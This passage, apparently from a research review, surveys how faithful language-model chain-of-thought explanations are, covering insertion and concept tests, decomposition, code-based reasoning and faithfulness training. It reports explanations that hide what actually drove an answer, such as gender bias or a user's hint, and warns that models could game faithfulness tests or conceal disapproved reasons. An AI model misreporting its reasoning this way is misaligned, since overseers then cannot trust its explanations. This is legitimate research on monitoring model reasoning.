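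The researcher's choice of words largely determines how rare these insertions are, so phi-CCT scores from studies that insert different words aren't directly comparable. Some versions of the counterfactual test have a similar problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts every insertion that leaves the answer unchanged as a pass. By that measure, the concise explanations would score 0.970 and the comprehensive ones 0.995, and the difference between them would almost disappear.

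Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, combines results from prompts that ask for explanations of different lengths. Each prompt gives one point on a graph, with $F$ on the horizontal axis and $T$ on the vertical. The score is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and the corners (0,0), (1,1) and (1,0). A model scores 0.5 if its mentions are unrelated to influence, and a perfect score is 1.

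In the example above, either the concise or the comprehensive explanations alone would give an area of 0.65. Together they give 0.725, because the model can provide more or less detail on request while its mentions stay informative. Answer-changing insertions are rare, which makes $T$ less certain but doesn't affect these figures.

### What 75 models showed

The same 2025 study is the largest test of these measures. Siegel and colleagues tested 34 open-weight base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and seven proprietary models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, they made 20,000 random insertions of an adjective or adverb, after using another model to filter out the least natural ones.

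Every prompt had ten worked examples. The researchers drew new examples for each test question but kept them the same before and after the insertion. They tested both orders. For the instruction-tuned models, they also compared examples with and without human explanations, and used five length settings: "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive", "very comprehensive" and no length instruction.

Most insertions had little effect. On ComVE, only 1.4% changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. At that rate, 1,000 insertions would change about 14 answers, too few to compare two prompts reliably.

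Asking this model for concise explanations gave higher CCT and phi-CCT scores than asking for comprehensive ones, as in the worked case. Putting the explanation before the answer generally did not improve accuracy or faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the models may not have needed to reason before answering on these tasks.

The paper's appendix reports that base models imitating human explanations had the highest phi-CCT scores on e-SNLI, while instruction-tuned models scored highest on ECQA. Imitation lowered both mention rates on e-SNLI and ComVE, where the human explanations are shorter than what instruction-tuned models write by default, and raised both on ECQA, where they are longer. Base models closely matched the length of the human explanations.

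Adding human explanations to the examples also made the instruction-tuned models write explanations closer in length to the human ones. Their results fell between those of the base models and those of instruction-tuned models that saw only questions and answers, so the human examples may have changed the scores mainly by changing how much the models wrote. In the Qwen2.5 results, base and instruction-tuned models of the same size often had a similar trade-off between $T$ and $F$ and differed mainly in where they fell along it.

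This doesn't settle the worry that a model imitating human explanations describes human reasons instead of its own. Siegel and colleagues point out that a good score could be partly a coincidence. If a task has one natural solution, a capable model may solve it that way and may separately have learned to write the explanation people find most natural. The explanation will then match the model's process even though the model isn't reporting on it. They suggest testing for this by using tasks with several plausible solutions and changing something that affects only some of those solutions.

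One of the researchers' ComVE examples shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The prompt contained human explanations, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to choose which of two sentences violated common sense, one saying that summers are always rainy and the other that they are always cold. It chose the rainy one and explained that summers are typically warm or hot, not rainy. When the researchers changed "summers" to "tragic summers" in the rainy sentence, the model chose the cold one with a probability of 100.0% and explained that summers are typically warm, not cold. A person could have written either explanation, but the second does not indicate that adding "tragic" changed the answer.

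The test can also misjudge explanations, because it only checks for the inserted word or another form of it. It misses synonyms, and it counts the word as mentioned even when the explanation says the word is irrelevant. If a question already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, inserting another may not change the answer, even if the model uses both.

Training models to do well on these tests could make such flaws worse. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to be faithful except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

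### Testing ideas instead of words

People usually want to know whether a factor such as a job candidate's age or gender affected the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

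To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues have a second model list the concepts in a question, suggest other values for each one, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then give the original and altered questions to the model under test several times. The effect of a concept $C$ on the answer $Y$ to question $x$ is:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

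Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the versions of the question with other values of $C$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The second model also reads the explanations for all the versions and estimates how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation, across its concepts, between this rate and the actual effect. It is high when the explanations most often cite the concepts that affect the answer most.

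A question may have only a few concepts, and each extra response costs money, so separate estimates for each question would be unreliable. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that combines information from similar concepts and questions. They assume, for example, that if gender affects one hiring decision, it probably affects others by a similar amount, though not always in the same direction.

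They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical questions and on questions designed to reveal social bias. Some explanations omitted the influence of social bias, and others omitted the influence of safety measures. On the medical questions, some misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. These findings are more useful than a score alone, because an employer who learns that a model's explanations omit the influence of gender knows to avoid using that model to compare men with women.

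The method depends on the second model to judge correctly what an explanation implies and to change one concept without affecting others. Changing a candidate's age, for instance, might make the stated work experience implausible.

For few-shot prompts, this method and the word-insertion tests change the new question but not the worked examples, so they can't reveal the influence of a pattern in those examples, such as every answer being (A).

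### Are more capable models more faithful?

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they used the full chain of thought instead of no reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models' reasoning was often less faithful, and that a less capable model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters.

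On addition problems, the answers also depended less on the reasoning when the problems were easier. This suggests that the larger models relied less on their reasoning because they needed it less. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from chains of thought, so faithfulness did not consistently increase as models got smaller.

Siegel and colleagues found the opposite in 2025. Every measure improved with accuracy on the task, and within a model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which a model edits the input so that its answer would change. Each doubling in model size roughly doubled the odds of a faithful explanation, which would raise a 50% success rate to 67%. The estimate comes from overall scores that reuse the same datasets and model families, so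 the paper presents it as descriptive rather than causal.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A large model might not need written reasoning to judge a simple sentence pair, so it would score low on early answering. Its explanation might still mention the word that decided its answer, so it would score high on an insertion test.

Both kinds of score may also partly measure a model's ability. Bentham and colleagues (2024) repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison on three model families. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Bentham and colleagues were concerned that a model's preference for certain options could distort the results. A model that always picks (A) gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but this is weak evidence about the reasoning.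 They therefore adjusted the scores for how often a model's answer stayed the same when they shuffled the options. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that, after this adjustment, small models looked much less unfaithful and the score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74).

A similar doubt applies to the insertion tests. The words that change a capable model's answer may more often be ones that give a sensible reason for the change, and such words naturally appear in explanations. A weaker model's answer may more often change because of words such as "greyish" that no sensible explanation would mention. Scores could then rise with ability even if models became no better at reporting what influenced them. Siegel and colleagues caution that their results are for common-sense tasks on which a faithful explanation is usually also plausible.

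The choice of test doesn't explain every disagreement, however. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* measures reliance on written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, but finds that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of how developers trained them after pretraining. It also cites a 2026 study of 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy when researchers put errors into their mathematical reasoning. In the mistake test, a smaller loss is taken as a sign of less reliance on the text, but the larger models may have been better at correcting the errors.

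*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which intervenes at individual model layers, finds that larger models in a family are generally more faithful, though the pattern for two Gemma 2 models varied with the task.

Among reasoning models, training seems to affect faithfulness more than size does. *Lie to Me* found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness in 12 reasoning models (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, although both have 32 billion parameters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) likewise found that size didn't predict faithfulness. The best predictor was reinforcement learning on reasoning, but Grok and Gemini models were exceptions. The models that relied more on their reasoning were also more easily swayed by users' opinions.

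Model size is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular prompt will produce faithful explanations. A single test isn't enough either, because changing only the length of the explanations can raise one score and lower another. If people will monitor the reasoning before a model acts, early answering and inserted mistakes are the more relevant tests. If people will read explanations to learn which facts mattered, an insertion or concept test fits better. When comparing prompts with an insertion test, it helps to report both mention rates and the average length of the explanations alongside the score.

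## Choosing examples to make explanations more faithful

A prompt writer can use a faithfulness test to choose worked examples. The writer has the model explain its answers to a set of training questions, scores the explanations with the test, and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. If models copied faithfulness from their examples as readily as they copy length and style, their new explanations would be more faithful. Dhaini and colleagues selected examples this way to raise accuracy, but they didn't measure whether the models' new explanations were faithful.

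### Using the highest-scoring explanations

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) measured the faithfulness of explanations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used questions from AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They scored the explanations with Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test, but calculated the area over the curve separately for each chain of thought, using the probability the model assigned to its final answer after each step.

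The researchers collected explanations in two ways. In one, the model wrote a single explanation for each training question, always choosing the most probable next token. In the other, it wrote ten varied explanations per question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. They built prompts from each collection using either random or top-ranked examples. They compared these four kinds of prompt with a zero-shot prompt and with one whose examples had correct answers but no explanations.

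The table averages the paper's results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Worked examples | Accuracy | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.37 |
| Answers without explanations | 61% | 0.39 |
| One explanation per question, random choice | 59% | 0.38 |
| One explanation per question, highest-scoring | 59% | 0.39 |
| Best of ten explanations, random choice | 61% | 0.40 |
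| Best of ten explanations, highest-scoring | 58% | 0.39 |

Every kind of example raised the average score slightly, including examples with no explanations in them. In the appendix to Ley and colleagues' paper, the highest-scoring examples did better than random ones in six of 18 comparisons, worse in eight and equally well in four. These results don't support the paper's claim that the highest-scoring examples improved faithfulness more than random ones did, except for Llama on TruthfulQA.

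The appendix also compares each score with the zero-shot score. There are 72 comparisons, including those for a further set of prompts that used only explanations that had led to correct answers. Twelve have a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about four, and six of those twelve are for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA. When the scores are compared with those from examples without explanations, only five of the 72 differences have a p-value below 0.05, and in two of those the explanations had lowered the score.

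Ley and colleagues also conclude that more faithful explanations come with lower accuracy. The clearest case is again GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where, with one explanation per question, using the highest-scoring examples instead of random ones raised its faithfulness score from 0.04 to 0.09 and cut its accuracy from 93% to 81%. Both faithfulness scores were so low because GPT-4 answered these questions just as well without reasoning. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo became both more accurate and more faithful on LogiQA with the highest-scoring examples, and most of the accuracy figures have margins of about five points either way.

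### A score that rewards holding back the answer

The researchers used the same test, early answering, to choose the examples and to judge the results. This is a problem because the test can give a solution a higher score just for stating its answer later. Take two four-step solutions to the café problem that contain the same sums. One says in its second step that the café has 66 cups and checks this in the remaining steps. The other doesn't mention 66 until the last step. Suppose the model gives 66 a probability of 0.2 until the number appears in the text and 1 from then on. The first solution then scores 0.3 and the second 0.7, even if the model found the answer in the same way both times.

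Selecting for high scores would therefore favour solutions that withhold the answer until late, and a model could raise its own score by imitating them. It would also favour hard questions, because a model that can't guess the answer gives it a low probability at the start. A confusing prompt might also raise the score by lowering that initial probability. That would fit the results for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the score rose as accuracy fell.

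Ley and colleagues also trained Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the explanations they had selected, and the results add to the doubt. On LogiQA, training on the highest-scoring explanations raised Llama's score from 0.41 to 0.44, while training on questions and answers with no explanations raised it to 0.65. A model seems unlikely to learn to report its reasoning from data that contains none, so the training more likely changed how sure the model was of its answer after reading only part of a solution. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 after training on the highest-scoring explanations, but it rose to 0.49 after training on all the explanations.

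A better experiment would choose examples by early answering and judge the new explanations by a different test, such as changing the question. Still, using one test for both should have made an improvement easier to find, yet the gains were close to zero. Shifting Llama's activations in a direction associated with high scores also had little effect.

### Twenty test questions

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used Matton and colleagues' concept test, which doesn't depend on when the answer appears. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the explanations don't track what affects the answer.

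The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models on MedQA and on BBQ, whose questions are designed to reveal social stereotypes. They drew the worked examples from 10 questions in each dataset and tested the models on 20 others. They collected 25 responses to each test question and to each altered version of it. The table gives the faithfulness scores with their 90% confidence intervals.

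| Dataset and model | No examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.613 [0.319, 0.913] | 0.509 [0.221, 0.813] | 0.489 [0.194, 0.792] |
| BBQ, Llama 70B | 0.683 [0.372, 0.958] | 0.692 [0.392, 0.989] | 0.610 [0.319, 0.912] |
| BBQ, Llama 8B | 0.658 [0.361, 0.944] | 0.649 [0.351, 0.937] | 0.682 [0.381, 0.961] |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.169 [−0.112, 0.470] | 0.205 [−0.063, 0.515] | 0.206 [−0.089, 0.495] |
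| MedQA, Llama 70B | 0.217 [−0.066, 0.510] | 0.146 [−0.140, 0.437] | 0.153 [−0.121, 0.461] |
| MedQA, Llama 8B | 0.286 [−0.010, 0.585] | 0.143 [−0.131, 0.442] | 0.282 [0.010, 0.577] |

McMillan and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that both the number and the quality of the examples significantly affect faithfulness. GPT-4.1-mini's score on BBQ fell by 0.124 between no examples and ten, but each score is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction. If the two scores were independent, the fall would be about half its standard error. Scores for the other models and on MedQA don't change in a consistent direction.

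Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. Every score used the same 20 questions, so comparing the prompts question by question might have been more sensitive. The tables give intervals only for the separate scores, however. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.06 would take about 25 times as many questions, or 500 per dataset.

The evidence on example quality comes from giving GPT-4.1-mini three examples written by Llama 70B, and giving Llama three written by GPT-4.1-mini. On BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.509 to 0.489 and Llama's from 0.692 to 0.611. On MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.205 to 0.162, but Llama's rose from 0.146 to 0.237. McMillan and colleagues take this to mean that examples work best when they reflect a model's own way of thinking, but three small falls and one slightly larger rise are too little evidence for that conclusion.

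They also compared four prompts. The standard one used the phrase "let's think step by step". In the second, they asked for the answer and then an explanation. In the third, they asked for a reasoning trace and an answer, which they evaluated separately. In the fourth, they replaced the key concepts in the question with labels such as "[Location]" and asked the model which concepts it needed to see. The model then answered with only those concepts revealed.

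GPT-4.1-mini's scores on BBQ were 0.613, 0.419, 0.254 and 0.561, in that order. The gap between 0.613 and 0.254 is the largest between two prompts for any model, but even there the intervals overlap. The way of asking may well matter more than the number of examples, but that also needs a larger test.

Hiding the concepts didn't score higher than the standard prompt for any model on BBQ, even though a model can't be influenced by a detail it never saw. On MedQA, it cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 78% to 61%.

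### Splitting a question into parts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also tests a method based on controlling what the model sees at each step. The worked examples teach the model to break a question into smaller ones. For instance, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates a question about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

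In the version called factored decomposition, software runs this in separate stages:

1. The model reads the original question and writes a list of subquestions. Some may refer to the answers to others.
2. The software gives each subquestion that is ready to a fresh copy of the model's context, without the original question or the other subquestions.
3. The model reads the answers and updates its list, for example by filling in a date that a later subquestion needs. This repeats until the model signals that it has enough information.
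4. The model reads the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses the final answer.

A second version, chain-of-thought decomposition, uses the same format of subquestions and answers, but the model writes everything in a single pass with the original question in its context. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of the format from that of the fresh contexts.

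The researchers tested an Anthropic chat model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. They used 300 questions from each of four datasets: StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA. All the few-shot prompts used the same 14 example questions. They started with simple examples and added others to fix failures they noticed, such as subquestions that made no sense on their own.

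| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one go | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Early-answering score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is (A) | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

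The format alone tripled the share of answers that changed after an inserted mistake. It didn't protect the model from a user's wrong suggestion, and may have made it more vulnerable. Answering subquestions in fresh contexts seems to have provided that protection. When the model answers "When was the band Paramore formed?", it can't see that the user favours "no", so the suggestion can't affect the date unless the model carried it into the subquestion.

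The last row shows no clear difference between the methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. With the same pattern, examples that contained only answers lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Every question in two of the four datasets has only two options, which makes the result hard to compare with Turpin and colleagues' result.

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but 2.1 points more accurate than prompting with examples without reasoning.

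With this method, a reader can be fairly sure that the answers to the subquestions don't depend on hidden influences in the original question. The other two stages are less trustworthy, because the model sees the original question when it chooses the subquestions and again when it gives its final answer. It could ask only about facts that favour one option, or ignore a subanswer that supports another. The remaining loss of 9.2 points suggests that the model did something like this. The researchers also saw cases where the subanswers supported several options and the model picked the right one without explaining why.

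The answers to the subquestions also come without explanations. A reader can check "Paramore was formed in 2004" against a reference book, but the text doesn't describe how the model produced that answer. This matters little for dates. It matters more when a subquestion is about which of two job candidates seems more reliable, because the judgement that needed explaining is then in the answer to the subquestion, still unexplained.

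### Leaving the calculation to a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, went further and took the final step away from the model. Their worked examples show how to translate a question into code, with a comment above each part, and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. Here is the café problem in this style:

```
# 1. How many cups does the café start with? (stated: "48 cups")
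cups_start = 48
# 2. How many do the staff break? (stated: "break 6 of them")
cups_broken = 6
# 3. How many cups do they buy? (stated: "3 boxes of 8 cups")
cups_bought = 3 * 8
# 4. How many cups are there now? (depends on 1, 2 and 3)
cups_now = cups_start - cups_broken + cups_bought
```

The model stops there, and Python runs the lines and returns 66. For other tasks, the model learns from the examples to write in other formal languages. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of the apple and water, along with a rule that the answer is yes only if the apple is denser. A logic program then applies the rule. For household robots, the model states a goal and a planning program works out the actions.

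In an ordinary chain of thought, the answer may not follow from the reasoning, as it must when a program calculates it. Lyu and colleagues cite an output from Wei and colleagues' experiments about John, who has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The model's reasoning counted all 13 sets as sold, calculated his money in two inconsistent ways, and ended with $200. The model then answered that he had 0 sets left, a number that appears nowhere in the calculation. (He needed $165, so he sold 11 and has two left.)

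The method prevents the model from producing the answer directly from the prompt, as Camburu and colleagues did by using two networks. Unlike their second network, a Python interpreter can't predict the answer from the wording of an explanation.

With six to ten examples per prompt, the method also usually improved accuracy. Using OpenAI's Codex, it beat ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten datasets, with relative gains of 6.3% on math word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relationships. Using GPT-4, it reached at least 95% accuracy on six datasets.

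The method doesn't explain why the model wrote that particular code, and Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim to explain the translation. Suppose the model has to sort product reviews, as in the Velmar blender example. It could translate the review into a single line that sets the label to "negative". The program would run this line exactly as written, but the code wouldn't show that the brand name had prompted it. The method therefore helps most when the difficult part of the task is calculation or logic, and least when it is a judgement the model makes before any code runs.

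The comments also need care, because nothing in the main experiments ensured that they matched the code. A comment could mention three boxes of eight while the code multiplied three by nine, and only the code would affect the answer. So the code is the faithful part, and a reader who can follow only the comments is relying on text that may not match it.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar approach, describes the reasoning as faithful only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues don't need this condition, because for them faithfulness depends on whether the code shows how the answer was produced, even if the code misrepresents the problem. If the model translates "breaks 6" as adding six cups, the code gives 78, and a reader can see the mistake that led to it.

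### Instructions compared with training

Decomposition and code change how the model reaches its answer. Another approach leaves that process alone and tries to make the model describe it more accurately, through prompting or training. Hase and Potts (2026) compared prompting with training in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or a fake comment marking one option as correct. A second model, the simulator, then read the question, the first model's reasoning and its answer, and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the reasoning admits that the cue decided the matter, the prediction is easy. The researchers combined two rates into one score:

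$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and the false positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If a model's explanations always attributed its answers to the cue, recall would be perfect but the false positive rate would be high, so the model would score badly.

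When the model's reasoning had misled the simulator, the researchers had the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence. They checked each rewrite with the simulator, allowing up to ten attempts, and trained the model towards the successful rewrites and away from the originals.

For comparison, they tested the untrained Qwen3-235B-A22B with four instructions: to reason from general principles, to give an exhaustive account, to satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, or to pass the simulation test, which the prompt described in detail. Describing the test worked best, raising the score by 11.1 points on a scale of 100, while training raised it by 35.9. With gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning style barely responds to instructions, they varied the reasoning effort instead, and the score stayed about the same.

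None of the four prompts included worked examples with explanations that attribute the answer to a cue. Such examples might work better than a description, or they might lead the model to report cues that hadn't influenced its answer. A test would need to measure false positives as well as recall.

On SNLI, training raised recall for gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3%, the G-mean would have risen from 34 to 92. In one example, a woman ate a doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt included the user's opinion that this wasn't wrong. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and still answered that it wasn't wrong.

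The training therefore made the model acknowledge the cues more often but didn't make it follow them less. By contrast, Chua and colleagues' consistency training reduced the cues' influence without getting the model to mention them.

The improvement carried over to cues and datasets that the model hadn't trained on, but it was much smaller for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. With those cues, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an option. Training on more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least", improved the simulator's accuracy by about two points. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Hase and Potts suspect that a model can't disclose the right influence when it can't tell which part of the question the test will change.

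Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of this training experiment costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. The training requires access to a model's weights or to a service that trains the model, which many people who write prompts don't have.

### Explanations built from the model's own behaviour

Instead of collecting explanations from people, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built them from what had influenced the model. They covered up each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's chosen label fell:

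$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the label the model chose for the text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the text with the word $w$ covered. The word with the largest effect became the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate".

The researchers trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations. They tested whether covering the word a model named would change the model's label. On a dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative, the label changed for 12.0% of the smaller model's explanations before training and 30.0% afterwards. For the larger model, the figures were 14.0% and 25.5%. Training on correct labels without explanations made almost no difference.

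The models also learned to cover the important word themselves, or to rewrite the text so that its label would change. Across three datasets and three kinds of explanation, scores rose in 15 of 18 cases. Some of the benefit remained when the models could name any number of words.

The explanations used for training passed only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model, so a 30% pass rate is better than it may sound. In many texts, no single word decides the label, so no one-word explanation can pass.

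Doi and colleagues used these explanations for training, but a prompt writer with access to a model's probabilities could also put a few in a prompt. These examples would at least explain the model's decisions rather than a person's. It is an open question whether the model would learn from them to identify its own influences or just to name emotional words.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found that a model can learn to recognize that something influenced its answer and still not mention it in an explanation. They inserted random words or a hint from the user into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the answer of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B. They first trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these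 replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. Yet when the trained models explained their answers, they often wrote something generic, such as that the word hadn't affected the decision.

The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't. This raised the phi-CCT on random words to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. On hints from a user, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error. Training on one kind of insertion mostly didn't improve results on the other, except that Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words.

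Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the records as the models changed. They acknowledge that a trained model may have scored better partly because its answers drifted towards the old records. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's answers or the original ones. If they use the original ones, they would show how well the explanations describe an earlier version of the model.

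The phi-CCT scores are much higher than they would be on ordinary data, because the researchers balanced their datasets so that half the insertions changed the answer. On balanced data, a model that mentions 77% of the insertions that changed its answer and 23% of the others has a phi-CCT of 0.54. If only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, as with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ComVE, it would score 0.15, and most of the insertions it mentioned would not have changed its answer.
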